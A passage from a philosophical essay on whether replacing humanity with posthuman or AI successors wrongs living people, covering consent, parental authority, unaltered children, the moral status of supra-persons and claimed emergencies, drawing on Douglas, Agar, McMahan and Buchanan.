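Imposed sterility wrongs living people, though it can sound mild because nobody dies early. In the story in *Why I am not a successionist*, for example, the llamas sterilise the chimpanzees "peacefully". But if someone secretly put a sterilising drug in the water, even people who never wanted children could complain that nobody had asked them. The children they would have had couldn't complain, since they never existed, so it is a mistake to look for the wrong only among future people.

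Economic pressure is harder to judge. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, describes how one person's voluntary enhancement can push others to follow just to stay as well off as they were. He says this might count as a soft form of coercion. It could also lead to ordinary coercion if a government saw how productive enhanced workers were and made enhancement compulsory. Similarly, a belief that schooling raises productivity helped make primary education compulsory.

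Pressure can even lead everyone to change when they would all prefer that nobody did. Suppose every family would most like to be the only one to change. Its second choice is that no family changes, its third is that every family does, and it would least like to be the only one left behind. Each family then does better by changing, whatever the others do. So they all change, though nobody forces them to, and end up with their third choice when they could have had their second.

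Not everyone who loses a competition has a complaint, though. Douglas imagines a student, Jane, who can't afford the latest textbook and takes a drug that improves her thinking. Her classmates lose an advantage over her, but that advantage was arguably unfair. Enhanced people might also benefit everyone else by speeding up science and lowering prices. The seriousness of a family's complaint depends mainly on what happens if it refuses enhancement. Daniel has little to complain about if he can decline implants and still find work and see a doctor, but much more if no employer will hire him.

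Free choice could still leave a few people behind. The last unaltered children in a town might have no one to play with. That is sad, but their neighbours did nothing wrong by having the children they wanted, just as young people who leave a village don't wrong those who stay. It would be different if companies had tricked the neighbours about what their artificial children would be like.

### Whether anyone can consent for humanity

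If every family decides only about its own children, nobody has to consent on humanity's behalf. Consent becomes a problem when some people's decision binds the rest. If 90% of the world's adults voted to end human reproduction, they would still have no right to sterilise the other 10%, even though a majority may decide where to build a motorway. A few companies that created humanity's replacements without asking anyone would have even less authority.

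A generation could end humanity without wronging anyone by force if all its members freely decided not to have children. In practice, some people would always choose to have them, and a few thousand would probably be enough to keep the species going. A small minority could therefore preserve humanity if people choose freely, but could end it through the other three paths. Preserving it is also less presumptuous, because later generations can still change their minds. One of Panickssery's readers asks how much consensus we should require before choosing between gene editing, uploading and AI. It seems reasonable to require more for changes that people can't reverse or can't opt out of.

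Parents make decisions for people who can't yet consent, so their authority might seem like a model. Agar explains that parents may overrule a child because the adult she will become will know better and might reject her choice. Responsible parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, for example, however persuasive her reasons are. Most children want to grow up, so they have reason to accept the authority of the adults they will become.

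Agar denies that posthumans would have the same authority over us. An adult who doesn't expect to undergo radical enhancement has no future posthuman self whose opinion he must respect. If he loves his wife or Jane Austen's novels, he can reasonably ignore a brilliant judge's verdict that this love is worthless. Posthumans therefore couldn't justify altering him by saying he would thank them later.

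Parental authority is also temporary, and parents hold it for the child's benefit. Mira's parents could agree to her treatment before birth because someone had to decide and the treatment was good for her. Even if they thought the human line should end, they could not have had her sterilised. Nor could they have agreed to the treatment for the neighbours' baby. The parental model thus supports considerable freedom to alter one's own children, within the limits Feinberg described, but no right to decide for humanity.

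### Whether people could still have unaltered children

Refusing alteration for oneself is easier to defend than refusing it for a child. One reader of Panickssery's essay thinks she should worry that most people will eventually see having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse, because the child would be more likely to suffer or would have a much worse life than it could have had.

Jeff McMahan (2009) suggests a reply in his discussion of a fetus that will grow into an adult with severe cognitive limitations unless doctors enhance it. He thinks the fetus has only a weak interest in the treatment, though most people would say it has a very strong one. In his view, the strength of an interest in a future good depends partly on how closely one's present mind connects to one's future mind, and a fetus has hardly any psychological connection to an adult. The untreated adult's interest in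 having a radically different mind is weak for the same reason. McMahan still thinks there is a strong impersonal reason to provide the treatment, because it is better that someone lives the better life, even if it is not much better for that individual's sake.

If McMahan is right, an unaltered woman of thirty couldn't complain much that her parents failed to make her posthuman, because the posthuman would have been almost a stranger to her. Oddly, she might have a better complaint about missing a small improvement in memory. McMahan's view is controversial, and he admits some of its implications are highly counterintuitive. It doesn't excuse parents who refuse to prevent disease, because a woman who got a preventable cancer would have the same mind as the healthy woman she could have been, and a very strong interest in having been healthy.

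An impersonal reason for enhancement would remain, and Shiller's argument depends on such reasons. But an impersonal reason is a poor basis for accusing parents of abuse, because abuse requires a child whom they have wronged.

How badly off an unaltered child would be also depends on what everyone else does. A shepherd's son three thousand years ago lost little by never learning to read, but a parent who kept a son from reading today would seriously harm him. If every school and workplace assumed that people had implants, an unaltered child might be miserable because of choices other people had made. It would then be unfair for those people to blame only the parents, and they would have some duty to keep schools and jobs in which unaltered people could do well. Another reader of Panickssery's essay asks how much we should subsidise people who wait for the second generation of uploading technology,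 and the same question arises about people who never want it.

Living apart would not end the disagreement. In a comment on the same essay, a reader imagines a strict religious community that brings up its children so that almost none of them can leave the faith. Outsiders must either let some of the children suffer or intervene and do something terrible to the parents. More land doesn't help, because the outsiders care about the children wherever they live. Likewise, posthumans who thought an unaltered childhood was cruel would still think so if it happened far away.

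One compromise would be to let people raise unaltered children, who could choose alteration when they grow up. The person who has to live with the choice would then make it. But parents would still have to decide about treatments that work only before birth.

### Whether posthumans would owe us equal standing

People who stayed as they were might also find that others no longer regarded them as equals. The philosopher Allen Buchanan thinks they would still be equals. Agar (2012) explains in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* that Buchanan treats being a person as a threshold. Anyone who can act on reasons and take part in holding people to account has the full moral status of a person, however well or badly they do it. On this view, Ruth doesn't count for less than a colleague who reasons better. A posthuman who reasoned far better than both of them would be an enhanced person with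 the same status.

McMahan is less sure. He imagines "supra-persons" whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He points out that most people would allow killing an innocent person if it were the only way to prevent the killing of enough others. If the required number is a thousand ordinary people, McMahan finds it plausible that it would be permissible to kill one of us to save only 900 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 of us.

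McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present capacities would not raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness seems to have emerged when simpler animal capacities improved together, and something equally important might emerge again. Supra-persons might, for instance, directly experience another person's feelings while reflecting on them from their own point of view. He thinks it is "too congenial to be true" that there is only one threshold and we are above it, though he concedes his speculations prove nothing.

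Agar defends higher statuses with the example of a language school that puts students of Spanish into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, but only one who improves enough moves up. Perhaps all human persons are equal because we are all in the intermediate class. Agar thinks we can't describe the advanced class because anyone who properly understood the reasoning it required would already be in it.

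Agar accepts that our inability to describe a higher status is also what we would expect if there were none. He therefore suggests deferring to sincere beings much cleverer than us, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999... equals 1. But mathematicians gain nothing if that is true, whereas posthumans would be ruling on their own privileges. Their sincerity wouldn't make their judgment reliable, since many slaveholders were sincere too. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than Agar, claiming that anyone who holds a view like Buchanan's must give the radically enhanced a higher status.

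Agar concludes that we shouldn't risk creating such beings, because their needs would take precedence over ours and we have no obligation to create them. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, is less worried, suggesting that unenhanced people might lose some protection from harm without the overall distribution of protection getting worse, though that would not help the people who lost it.

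Even on McMahan's figures, a higher status would not entitle anyone to replace us. His examples involve killing one person to save hundreds, while Alexander's aliens would kill billions and save no one. But McMahan also observes that most people will sacrifice an animal for a slightly better meal. Posthumans who came to see us as we see pigs could therefore do terrible things to us with a clear conscience.

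Political exclusion might become a problem sooner. Douglas notes that we exclude children from voting and run institutions too complex for some adults to take part in. Beings with far greater abilities might claim the same right to exclude us. But children get the vote when they grow up, whereas unaltered adults would be excluded permanently. The comparison with parents supports the unaltered, because a daughter who understands politics much better than her mother doesn't gain the right to take away her mother's vote.

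### When humanity would otherwise die out

Panickssery relaxes her opposition to AI successors, and Agar his to posthuman children, in an emergency where we couldn't have human descendants. This is consistent with their objection, which is to choosing other successors when we could have human descendants.

Agar's rescue would continue our families in an altered form, through posthuman children. AI successors would instead be heirs to families that had ended, much like the insurance that Lavazza and Vilaça propose. Someone who prefers her own kind, as Panickssery does, therefore has reason to try Agar's rescue first.

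Agar compares a person who accepts radical enhancement to escape death with someone who jumps from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff. Jumping is sensible only if the brakes have really failed. Even a 5% chance of human survival would be worth as much, in expected lives, as saving 400 million of the eight billion people now alive. It would be wrong to give up that chance to make the successors more comfortable. There would be little to object to if engineers could build successors without reducing that chance and the successors took over only after the last human had died.

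An emergency might also justify some compulsion. Courts sometimes order a blood transfusion to save the life of a child whose parents refuse it on religious grounds. If a plague were going to kill every unaltered child, a court could order alteration for the same reason. Adults could still refuse it for themselves, as they can refuse a transfusion.

People who already want to build successors have a motive to announce an emergency. Suppose a company says that AI will soon kill everyone and that its own system deserves to inherit the Earth. If the company is helping to create that danger, it could stop doing so instead of building an heir.
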